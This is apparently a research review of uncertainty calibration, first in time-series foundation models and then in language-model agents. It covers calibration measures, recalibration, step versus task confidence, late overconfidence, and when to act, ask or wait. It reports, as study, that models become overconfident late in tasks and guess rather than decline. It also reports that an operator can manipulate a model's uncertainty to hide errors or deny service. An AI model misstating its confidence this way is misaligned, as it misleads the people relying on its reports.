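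The choice among flexible forms of forecast distribution seems to matter little for calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the earlier study, Adler and colleagues attached new output layers to five existing networks and trained only those layers. Quantiles, Student's t distributions and mixtures of distributions gave very similar calibration. Normal distributions did worse and were consistently underconfident, possibly because they are too inflexible.

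### A favourable result on six datasets

Both studies take nine quantiles from each model, from 10% to 90%, and count how often the outcome falls below each one. If outcomes fall below the 90% quantile only 84% of the time, the error at that level is 6 percentage points. The calibration error is the average of these errors across the nine levels. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model and 50 points for one whose quantiles are always too high or always too low.

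A small calibration error can still matter. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution, and a model gets the mean right but understates the standard deviation by 27%. Its calibration error is about 5 points, but its 80% intervals contain only 65% of outcomes.

Adler and colleagues tested Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong on forecasts of up to 64 steps. For comparison, they trained two older kinds of forecaster on each dataset, the classical statistical model ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

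| Data | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly online reviews | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Daily shop sales | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Glucose, every five minutes | 3.1 to 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8 to 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Daily crime reports in New York | 1.4 to 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Monthly US patents | 15.4 to 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

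Every model was overconfident on the patent dataset. On the other datasets, the foundation models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, whereas networks that handle images and text are often overconfident. Adler and colleagues attribute this difference to the foundation models' training loss, which directly rewards correct quantiles.

Well-calibrated forecasts were not always informative. On glucose, four of the five models gave intervals about as wide as the corresponding ranges of the actual readings. The same was true on artificial random noise, where no forecaster could do better. A patient would probably learn little from the glucose intervals.

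A score that rewards sharpness as well as calibration is a poor test of calibration alone. On the glucose data, for example, ARIMA had the best result on a quantile-based version of the continuous ranked probability score, even though its calibration error was 14.1 points.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose that on each of 100 mornings, the reservoir's forecaster reports a 90% quantile for inflow one day ahead and another for seven days ahead. At each lead time, half of the quantiles are low because the weather looks quiet, and the other half are high. The table shows how often the inflow stayed below the quantile.

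| | Low predicted quantile | High predicted quantile | All mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead | 44 of 50 (88%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 94 of 100 |
| Seven days ahead | 39 of 50 (78%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 86 of 100 |

Pooled calibration counts all 200 forecasts. The inflow stayed below the predicted quantile in 180 of them, exactly 90%, so the pooled error is zero. Horizon-wise calibration checks each forecast distance separately and averages the errors. Here both errors are 4 points, so the average is also 4. Quantile-conditioned calibration goes further and compares only forecasts with similar predicted quantiles. The four groups have errors of 2, 10, 12 and 4 points, an average of 7.

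The errors always come in this order because each stricter measure removes one way for errors to cancel. An operator who saw only the pooled figure would not know that, on mornings that look quiet, inflow a week ahead exceeds the forecast's stated limit 22% of the time instead of 10%.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* applies all three measures to 14 models on 55 dataset configurations, including traffic, weather, energy and sales data. The table gives average errors for six of the models, in percentage points.

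| Model | Output | Pooled | Horizon-wise | Quantile-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Curve parameters | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Bins | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial-Base | Samples | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Horizon-wise error was 40% higher than pooled error on average. Sundial did worst, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

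A model can have a low pooled error and still be poorly calibrated in particular situations. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small, one of the smaller models, had a pooled error of 0.8 points, but its coverage varied with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 points at particular hours, and its horizon-wise error was 9.8 points. On air pollution data, its pooled error was 1.5 points, but when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. High forecasts tended to be too high and low forecasts too low, a pattern that was common across models and datasets.

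The quantile-conditioned figures overstate the problem somewhat, because small groups of forecasts would differ by chance even if the model were perfect. The researchers estimated this effect by shuffling the records of hits and misses among series. Chance accounted for roughly half to three-quarters of the increase from horizon-wise to quantile-conditioned error, but the increase was still statistically significant in 65% of the combinations of model and dataset that they could test.

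### How both studies can be right

Both studies tested Chronos-Bolt-Base and TiRex, and their results on the same measure nearly agree. The models' pooled errors average 5.8 and 5.6 points over Adler and colleagues' six datasets, including patents, and about 5 points each in the later study. Adler and colleagues' favourable study reported low errors on most datasets and treated patents as an exception, while the later study averaged easy and difficult datasets together and added stricter measures.

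Adler and colleagues did not test Sundial and Chronos-T5, the models with the worst results in the later study. Sundial learns to generate paths rather than predict quantiles, which fits their explanation that the training loss matters. But the loss can't be the whole explanation, because Chronos-T5 has about twice the pooled error of the early Moirai models, even though they all train on forms of the logarithmic score. Chronos-T5 feeds its own samples back at every step, which may account for some of the difference.

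Both sets of results mainly concern short forecasts. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* reports that, on 21 dataset configurations that also had longer tasks, horizon-wise error rose from 7.3 to 14.4 points as average forecast length increased from 49 to 737 steps.

### Correcting a model with its past errors

Recalibration changes the labels on a model's quantiles without retraining the model. If past outcomes fell below the stated 90% quantile only 80% of the time, that quantile is relabeled as the 80% quantile, and the user takes a higher quantile as the 90% one. Isotonic recalibration fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies and requires only that the curve never falls.

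Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle contained 77% of outcomes in the later part of the data. In the earliest forecasts, 5% of outcomes fell below the model's 2.1% quantile and 95% fell below its 97.5% quantile. Intervals between those two quantiles contained 91% of the later outcomes.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* fitted this correction to the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the rest, using 42 of the dataset configurations. The correction cut pooled error by 37%, horizon-wise error by 19% and quantile-conditioned error by 15%, but the horizon gap, which is the horizon-wise error minus the pooled error, grew by 24%. Models with large pooled errors improved most. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, compared with 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

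The researchers prove that if every step gets the same relabelling, the horizon-wise error can't fall below half the original horizon gap. In the reservoir example, the gap is 4 points, so the error must be at least 2 points. A higher quantile could raise coverage seven days ahead to 90%, but coverage one day ahead would stay at 94% or rise.

The proof generalizes this example. At a given level, let A be the total excess at steps with too much coverage, and B the total shortfall at steps with too little. Moving to a higher quantile never lowers coverage at any step, so it can't reduce A. Moving to a lower one can't reduce B. The total error after relabelling is therefore at least min(A, B). Over H steps, the average remaining error is at least min(A, B)/H, while the horizon gap at that level is

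2 × min(A, B) / H

A separate correction for each step would avoid this limit. The researchers leave that to future work, along with corrections that depend on the predicted value.

Corrections can also fail at quantile levels that weren't used to fit them. When the researchers fitted isotonic recalibration to the 10% to 90% quantiles and applied it to the 1% quantile, the average error at 1% rose from 7.7 to 10.3 points. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, reduced it to 3.9. A user who cares about rare floods therefore needs to know which levels the developer used for fitting.

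### When conditions change

The 37% improvement came from a correction fitted to earlier forecasts and tested on later ones, as it would be in real use. When the researchers instead drew the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, the improvement was 67%. A random sample probably represents the test period better, but it includes later forecasts that a user would not have yet. A developer who reports only the 67% figure makes recalibration look almost twice as effective as it is likely to be.

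Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, measured how coverage changed over time. For bike rentals around Washington, 80% intervals from Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 contained 78% to 82% of outcomes overall. But coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts sometimes fell below 60%, whereas it would rarely fall below 70% if misses were independent. Errors were largest in the busy summer months.

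For other series, even average coverage fell as the models forecast further ahead. For Colorado River flow, Chronos's 80% intervals contained 82% of outcomes one to four steps ahead but only 70% nine to sixteen steps ahead. For New York's electricity demand, TimesFM's coverage fell from 72% to 66% over the same distances.

Cho and Matteson's remedy multiplies the model's stated spread by a factor s, which they update after each error:

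sₜ² = ω + a·eₜ₋₁² + b·sₜ₋₁²

Here e is the last error divided by the model's predicted spread, and ω, a and b are fitted constants. A very large error therefore widens the next interval more than a near miss does, whereas adaptive conformal inference treats all misses alike. For electricity demand nine to sixteen steps ahead, TimesFM's coverage over 100 forecasts typically deviated from 80% by 6.2 points, down from 16.7. The advantage was smaller for 95% intervals many steps ahead.

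Moving a model to a new data source can harm calibration more than a change of season. In an example from outside time-series forecasting, *SteelAgent* (2026) reports that 90% intervals for the strength of steel had only about 38% coverage on a data source left out of training, a shortfall of 52.4 points. *Beyond Accuracy* did not examine such shifts. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods for maintaining coverage that researchers have not yet evaluated on foundation models.

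In energy forecasting, the calibration of foundation models compares well with that of the alternatives. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) finds Chronos better calibrated than an overconfident deep-learning baseline on day-ahead forecasts of solar, wind and electricity load. In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) trained two common tree-based methods, XGBoost and random forests, on energy data. Coverage of the 80% intervals typically fell short by 49 percentage points for XGBoost and 79 for random forests, whose intervals therefore contained almost none of the observed values. The researchers attribute this to poor calibration rather than to the methods themselves, and they repeated the training with a conformal correction.

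There is less clinical evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (Wang, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost all studies of vital-sign forecasting report only point errors. It also says that sensor drift, irregular sampling and changes in the mix of patients are common at the bedside.

Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, measured calibration using data from 25 people with type 1 diabetes. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, average coverage errors were 3 to 5 points for networks that output the parameters of a probability curve and 7 to 10 points for networks that relied on dropout. The stated uncertainty of the networks that output probability curves also tracked the size of their actual errors much better, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.15 to 0.23 for dropout.

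The correlation with clinical risk was only about 0.2 even for the better networks, partly because about 97% of predictions fell in the no-risk zone, which left little variation to explain. The test data came from later readings of the same 25 people, so the results do not show how well the intervals would work for a new patient.

### What to ask for beside a stated coverage

A reservoir operator who is promised 90% coverage should first ask about each end of the interval separately, because only inflows above the interval threaten a spill. An interval can contain 90% of inflows while 9% lie above it and 1% below. For this reason, *t₀* (2026), which introduces a new foundation model, reports coverage for each quantile as well as for intervals. Pooled over 97 forecasting tasks, coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at all eleven quantiles.

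The operator also needs to know the coverage at the lead time the decision depends on. At Lake Mendocino, where releases depend on forecasts three to five days ahead, coverage averaged over sixteen days could hide poor coverage on those days. If the decision depends on a week's total inflow, the supplier should report coverage for that total, which neither calibration study measured.

The next figures to report are coverage in dangerous cases, such as mornings when a storm looks likely, and coverage in the worst stretch of the record. Each figure needs the number of cases beside it. A supplier's intervals containing the inflow in all ten storms on record would be weak evidence, because a model with true coverage of 74% would do the same about 5% of the time. Forecasts on consecutive days often miss together, so 100 of them may provide much less information than forecasts for 100 separate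 storms.

A report of coverage should also give the average width of the intervals and the width that a simple forecast based on past seasons would need for the same coverage. Without that comparison, the operator can't tell whether the forecast is more informative than the historical range.

The operator should also ask whether a model may have seen the test series during training, which would make its results look too good. Obermeier and colleagues compared their datasets with each model's published training sources and found no overlap, but they could not check undisclosed sources. A trial on the operator's own river, with forecasts recorded before the outcomes are known, would avoid this problem and test the model under local conditions.

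## Confidence reports from language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task by writing text, some of which is commands to other software. It might search a database, read the result, ask a customer a question and then change a booking. The user mostly cares whether the whole task succeeds, so the most useful report is a probability of success that the agent updates as it works. Unlike the forecasting models in the previous section, which developers trained to output quantiles or samples, language models have no built-in output for this probability, so a developer has to derive it from something else.

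### Three signals

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it might write next, and a developer can combine these into a score for a whole answer or action. The developer can also run the model several times and measure how often the results agree, or ask the model to state its confidence, as a number or in words such as "fairly sure". *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares these three methods.

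| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's internal probabilities, which most leading models do not consistently provide | None | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about substance |
| Agreement among samples | Text output only | Several runs instead of one | Too expensive for long tasks |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | About a line of text | No theory links the number to a real frequency |

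*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the wording problem with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". If a model gives these answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, their entropy is 1.56 bits, although the model has no doubt about the city. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and computing entropy over the groups. Actions are much harder to group. Commands to delete two different files may differ by one character, while reading a file before a search may have the same result as reading it afterwards.

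Disagreement can also be harmless. Oh and colleagues point out that high uncertainty at a step may mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions would work equally well. Repeated sampling is also impractical when actions have real effects, because an agent can't book the same flight ten times to see whether the results agree.

Stated confidence avoids most of these difficulties, but it depends on how developers trained the model. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences can make stated confidence less reliable and more overconfident. Oh and colleagues say that stated confidence also tends to become too high as an agent's record of past steps grows longer and noisier.

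### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated task

It is tempting to multiply an agent's confidence in each step to get the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues show that this can fail even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Let Yₜ be 1 if step t achieves its own goal and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the task succeeds. The agent states a confidence cₜ in each step and a forecast R̂(hₜ) for the whole task, based on the history so far. The two kinds of calibration are:

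step calibration: P(Yₜ = 1 | cₜ = p) = p

task calibration: P(Y = 1 | R̂(hₜ) = r) = r, separately for every t

In their counterexample, a task has two steps, and a single hidden coin toss decides both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence is calibrated for each step. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the task succeeds with probability 1/2. If step 1 instead succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the confidences and their product stay the same, but the task never succeeds.

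Real tasks can have either kind of link. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account will probably get every later step wrong. An agent that spends most of its time on a thorough search may leave too little for later steps. The same problem arose with the daily intervals in a seven-day inflow forecast, because the chance that all seven would contain the actual inflow depended on how their misses were linked.

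Multiplication does work with the right factors. Let qₜ be the chance that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. By the chain rule from the first section, the task's chance of success is exactly q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T. Step calibration only ensures that the stated confidences average out to pₜ, the overall success rate of step t. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the difference this makes:

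|P(Y = 1) − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|

In the coin example, p₂ is 1/2 and q₂ is 1 or 0, so the bound is 1/2 and the actual gap is 1/4. Each term depends on how strongly a step is linked to the ones before it:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and success at step k. Suppose a step succeeds 95% of the time and the correlation is 0.1. The gap is 0.7 percentage points if 90% of runs had no errors before that step, and 3.3 points if only 30% had none. The terms grow and add up, so the bound soon becomes useless. In a typical 20-step case, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13.

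The bound covers the product of the steps' true success rates, and an agent's stated confidences can add further error. Lin and colleagues measured the effects of dependence between steps and of errors in stated confidence on chains of four unrelated questions. Step confidences with calibration errors of 16 to 20 percentage points gave products with errors of 36 to 53 points. They detected a correlation between errors in only one condition, and it was small and barely distinguishable from zero. In that condition, overconfidence at single steps shifted the product by 47 points, while dependence between steps shifted it by only 5. Because the questions were unrelated, little dependence would be expected.

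### Errors that an agent can repair

The product formulas assume that no failed step can be repaired, but an agent that repeats a failed search or undoes a wrong edit can still finish its task. Task calibration avoids this assumption because it compares the forecast with the final result.

One could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards. In the example where the steps need opposite results from the coin, step 1 would then always count as a failure, so a confidence of 50% would no longer be calibrated. This removes the problem in that example, but not when both steps succeed on heads, because the labels don't change and the product is still 1/4 instead of 1/2. Under this labelling, a task succeeds exactly when its last step counts as a success, so multiplying in the earlier steps counts the same failures more than once. Lin and colleagues' conclusion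 that the labelling removes the problem is therefore too broad. They also note that nobody can observe the labels while the agent is working.

In their longest experiment, agents often repaired their first error but rarely went on to succeed. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, did simulated household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based environment, with a limit of 50 steps. ALFWorld's built-in planner can calculate how many steps remain to the goal, so a step that increases this number is an error. The first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, each model's stated confidence in its action averaged about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, yet only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed.

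Lin and colleagues attribute these failures to the steps spent undoing the damage. Difficult chores may also cause both the errors and the failures, so the figures don't show how many tasks an earlier warning would have saved.

### Telling success from failure

Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer while following a company's rules. They used GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 and averaged each signal over the whole conversation. The scores below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen success is rated more certain than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

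| Model and task | Success rate | Average log probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Only GPT-4.1's signals on telecom tasks had a statistically significant rank correlation with success. No signal was best in every case, and one chosen for its performance on telecom tasks could be useless on retail tasks.

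Averaging uncertainty over turns is part of the problem, because it gives early uncertainty the same weight as doubt that remains when the agent changes a booking. Agents often begin with an incomplete request and then ask questions or look up records, so early uncertainty may be appropriate and soon resolved. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed conversations than of successful ones.

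The customer's messages are uncertain too, and the agent's model estimates that uncertainty poorly. Oh and colleagues compared how probable the messages were under the agent's model and under the model that wrote them, and found large differences. Developing better methods also requires better data, since only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks they surveyed have labels for every turn.

### Late overconfidence

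Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step to forecast their chance of final success. Besides the two household runs, they tested Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. These runs were limited to six steps and averaged about three. Each gap below is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

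| Model | Task | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps | Calibration error, all steps pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 | 65.0 |

To get the pooled error, they sorted all the forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and averaged the gap between forecast and outcome, ignoring its direction. Qwen2.5-32B's 12.5 points conceal a drift from 16.6 points of underconfidence at the first step to 32.0 points of overconfidence at the sixth. All four models were more overconfident late in a task than early on. (Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.)

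Some of this drift would appear even if an agent never changed its forecast. Suppose half of all tasks succeed by step 20 and the rest fail at step 50. A constant forecast of 50% is correct at step 1 but far too high at step 40, when only failing tasks are left. The household tasks had this pattern. Qwen3.5-9B's easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Llama also became more confident over time, which added to the drift. Its gaps imply that its average stated chance of success rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten.

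A monitor that uses only the number of steps taken is therefore a strong baseline for stated confidence. Lin and colleagues fitted one to past runs and compared the two. On the household tasks, the step number separated successes from failures much better, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama. Because 0.293 is well below chance, higher stated confidence from Llama was a sign of failure. On the questions, Gemini's stated confidence did better than the step number because nearly all its runs were of similar length. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to be conclusive. The step-number monitor's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies in all four cases, though the difference for Qwen2.5-32B was again inconclusive.

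The comparison favours the monitor in one respect, since it was trained on past outcomes and the agents' forecasts were not. Recalibrating Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts on past runs cut the pooled error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. As with the forecasting models in the previous section, applying the same correction at every step can't fix errors that change from step to step. For Llama, recalibration reduced the pooled error to almost zero by turning nearly every forecast into 11%, the share of all forecasts that came from successful runs. The recalibrated forecasts were calibrated but uninformative, like those of the forecaster who always states the base rate.

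On the household tasks, both models' confidence in single steps was too low on average, while their late forecasts of success on the whole task were too high, so a developer has to check the two separately. The steps' outcomes were also not independent, as the theory suggests. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the steps' true success rates gave a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but the actual rate was 62%. Over 50 steps the figures were 14% and 27%, and the bound on the gap had grown to 76 percentage points.

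The same drift appeared in every run, which is strong evidence that a single pooled figure can mislead. The results are weaker evidence about the best agents now in use, because the long runs came from small open models in one simulated environment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the strongest of the four models, did only short tasks.

### Losing doubts between steps

Each step an agent takes usually receives the previous step's result without its uncertainty. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, use the example of an assistant that answers questions about company policy. A staff member asks whether a contractor may have an exception for buying a laptop. The system finds rules about employees but little about contractors, and records that its evidence is thin. If it passes only a fluent draft answer to the next component, that component receives no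 warning about the thin evidence. Xia and colleagues argue that later oversight can't restore a warning lost between components, so a person who reviews the final answer may never learn of it.

A simple remedy is to carry forward a probability of error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, do this for teams of agents that send each other messages. Let u be the chance that an agent makes a new mistake, rᵢ the chance that incoming message i is wrong, and αᵢ the chance that the agent accepts that message if it is wrong. The chance that the agent's own output is wrong is then

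r = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − α₁r₁) × (1 − α₂r₂) × …

Suppose an agent makes its own mistakes 5% of the time and receives one message with a 20% chance of being wrong. If it accepts wrong messages 90% of the time, its output has a 22% chance of being wrong. If it checks carefully and accepts only 20% of wrong messages, that chance falls to 9%. An estimate based only on the agent's own mistakes would be 5% in both cases.

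The formula treats errors in different messages as independent. With two such messages and 90% acceptance, it gives 36%, but if both messages repeat the same faulty source, the true figure is still 22%. The acceptance rate is also self-reported by the model, so it may be as unreliable as other stated confidence.

In tests with teams of four agents on mathematics, medicine and programming, adding this formula to existing signals raised AUROC by 6.1% on average. A second measure, the gain in accuracy from discarding the most uncertain answers, rose by 47.6%, but many of its starting values were close to zero, which makes relative gains look large. One of the largest improvements was in a team answering medical questions, where the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.600 to 0.791. In a few other settings it fell.

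*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUPA, a method for tracing uncertainty through a single agent's work. RUPA builds a graph that connects each step to the earlier steps it depends on, repeats or responds to. It passes uncertainty along these connections, giving more weight to recent steps and to links such as repeated actions and error messages. Averaged over three benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the best rival's for each of six open models. RUPA's AUROC ranged from 0.861 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.577 for GPT-OSS-120B, which is close to chance. Replacing the connections with random ones removed most of the benefit in the one model used for this test.

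RUPA also helped agents choose actions. When Qwen3.5-27B generated several possible actions at each step and took the one with the lowest uncertainty score, it solved 21% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-2, a set of command-line problems. It solved 11% when it chose among the actions at random and 15% with the best competing method. This improvement is better evidence of usefulness than a small gain in AUROC. However, none of the competing methods predicted failure from the step number alone. Stuck agents tend to repeat themselves in long runs, so part of RUPA's advantage in predicting failure may come from the length of the run.

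A single probability of error still leaves out the alternative answers. Suppose an agent concludes in one step that a contract ends in March, with a 60% chance for March, 35% for May and 5% for some other month. In the next step, it finds an invoice that is four times as likely if the contract ends in May as in any other month. If the first step passed on the whole list, the agent can calculate that May now has a 68% chance. If it passed on only "March, 60%", the agent can tell that March may be wrong but has no alternative to compare it with.

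*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on such a list of candidate answers. Each candidate comes with a weight and a compressed record of the model's internal state, and a small trained network revises the weights when new evidence arrives. The paper tests this on four question sets with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, giving one part of the evidence to the step that proposes the candidates and another to the step that revises them. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight settings, from 0.62 to 0.85, and its final answers were also the most accurate. It processed 61% fewer tokens than a method that prompts the model to reflect on its uncertainty in writing, and 71% fewer than one that samples alternative runs.

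Passing on only the candidates' probabilities corrected fewer errors than passing on the full record, so the internal states carried useful information. Relying on these states limits the method, because a developer needs access to them and may have to retrain the network for each new model. Questions with a short list of possible answers are easier to summarize than an unfinished piece of software.

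### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and gets zero for declining. Scores run from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best score was 13. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 44. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, which lowered most models' scores, so later results aren't comparable with these.

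Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In September 2026, the three lowest rates it listed were 1%, 12% and 13%.

A model can have a low guessing rate and still know little. The rate of 1% belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a score of 43, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, or nearly three quarters of those it didn't get right. Reports should give accuracy alongside the guessing rate, just as they should give an interval's width alongside its coverage.

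Ordinary tests count only correct answers, which rewards guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess right on 10% of the others. A model that always guesses would score 64, while one that declines whenever it doesn't know would score 60.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 28 |
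| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

A developer who trains or selects models by accuracy will prefer the one that makes 36 false statements. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any chance is enough. AA-Omniscience sets the threshold at 50%. If a wrong answer hurts a user nine times as much as a correct one helps, the user would want a threshold of 90%, by the same calculation that gave the shop its 90% quantile.

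The rankings that developers compete on are starting to include penalties for wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which has such a penalty, is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis also describes a separate index for models that make decisions, which includes a multiple-choice exam with an option to decline. But any fixed penalty assumes one view of how much worse a wrong answer is than declining, and this varies between uses. A test that asked for a probability with each answer and used a proper scoring rule would reward honest reporting and let each user choose a threshold.

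Better incentives would not remove every false statement. Lin and colleagues cite a proof by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that a language model calibrated to its training text must sometimes invent facts of the kind that appear there only once. The result concerns models that always answer, so a model can avoid inventing such facts by declining to answer. Declining is more complicated for an agent in the middle of a task than for a model taking a quiz, because it may leave a booking half changed.

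## Acting, waiting, asking or stopping

An agent that is uncertain about its next step can take it anyway, wait for more information, ask someone or stop. To choose well, it needs estimates of how likely a mistake is and how much harm or delay each option would cause.

### When asking is worth its cost

Suppose an assistant can either make a decision itself or ask a person who always gets it right. Let p be the chance that the assistant makes an error, L the cost of an error and c the cost of asking. Acting costs pL on average, so the assistant should act when

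pL < c

and ask otherwise. Lin and colleagues trace such rules to Chow (1970), who studied classifiers that may decline to answer at a fixed cost.

If an error costs 1,000 and asking costs 20, the assistant should ask whenever the risk of error is above 2%. Suppose 90 of its next 100 decisions each carry a 0.5% risk and the other ten each carry a 20% risk.

| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of asking | Total |
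|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 2,450 | 0 | 2,450 |
| Always ask | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Follow accurate reports | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Follow reports that put the risky ten at 1% | 2,450 | 0 | 2,450 |
| Follow reports that put every decision at 2.45% | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Following reports that understate the risk of the risky ten is worse than ignoring reports and always asking. The reports in the last row give the average risk, 2.45%, so they are perfectly calibrated, but they save nothing compared with always asking.

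Inaccurate reports can also be harmless until the cost of asking changes. An assistant that reports 0.1% for the safe decisions and 3% for the risky ones still asks about exactly the right ten. But if the person gets busier and the cost of asking rises to 40, the threshold rises to 4%. The assistant then acts on all 100 decisions, at a cost of 2,450, compared with 850 if its reports were accurate.

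*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains that calibration alone cannot correct a wrong ranking of cases by risk. It also shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while the model stays accurate. For example, a lender could make its model uncertain about unwanted applicants, then reject them and claim to be cautious. As a defence, Rabanser proposes auditing the model's calibration and verifying its computations.

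If the person asked errs with probability e, asking is worthwhile only when (p − e)L > c. At a 20% risk, asking someone who errs 5% of the time reduces the expected loss by 150, well above the cost of 20. The reduction falls to 10, below that cost, if the person errs 19% of the time. Lin and colleagues describe learning to defer, a set of methods that learn this comparison from data. They cite a proof that common training methods based on the model's confidence can miss the best rule even with unlimited data.

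### Waiting and irreversible steps

In the reservoir example from the first section, a storm may bring 13 million cubic metres of water on day 4. On day 3, the operator can start releasing water or wait for the next morning's forecast, which will settle whether the storm is coming. The penalties are as follows.

| | Storm comes | Storm turns away |
|---|---|---|
| Start releasing on day 3 | 8 | 4 |
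| Wait until day 4 | 104 | 0 |

If the chance of the storm is q, releasing early costs 4 + 4q on average and waiting costs 104q. Waiting is better only if q is below 4%.

Suppose the channel could carry 6 million a day instead of 4 million. The operator could then wait, release 6 million on day 4 if the storm came, and spill nothing, so waiting would be the best choice at any value of q. The forecast is equally uncertain in both cases, but only the wider channel lets the operator prevent a spill after the news arrives.

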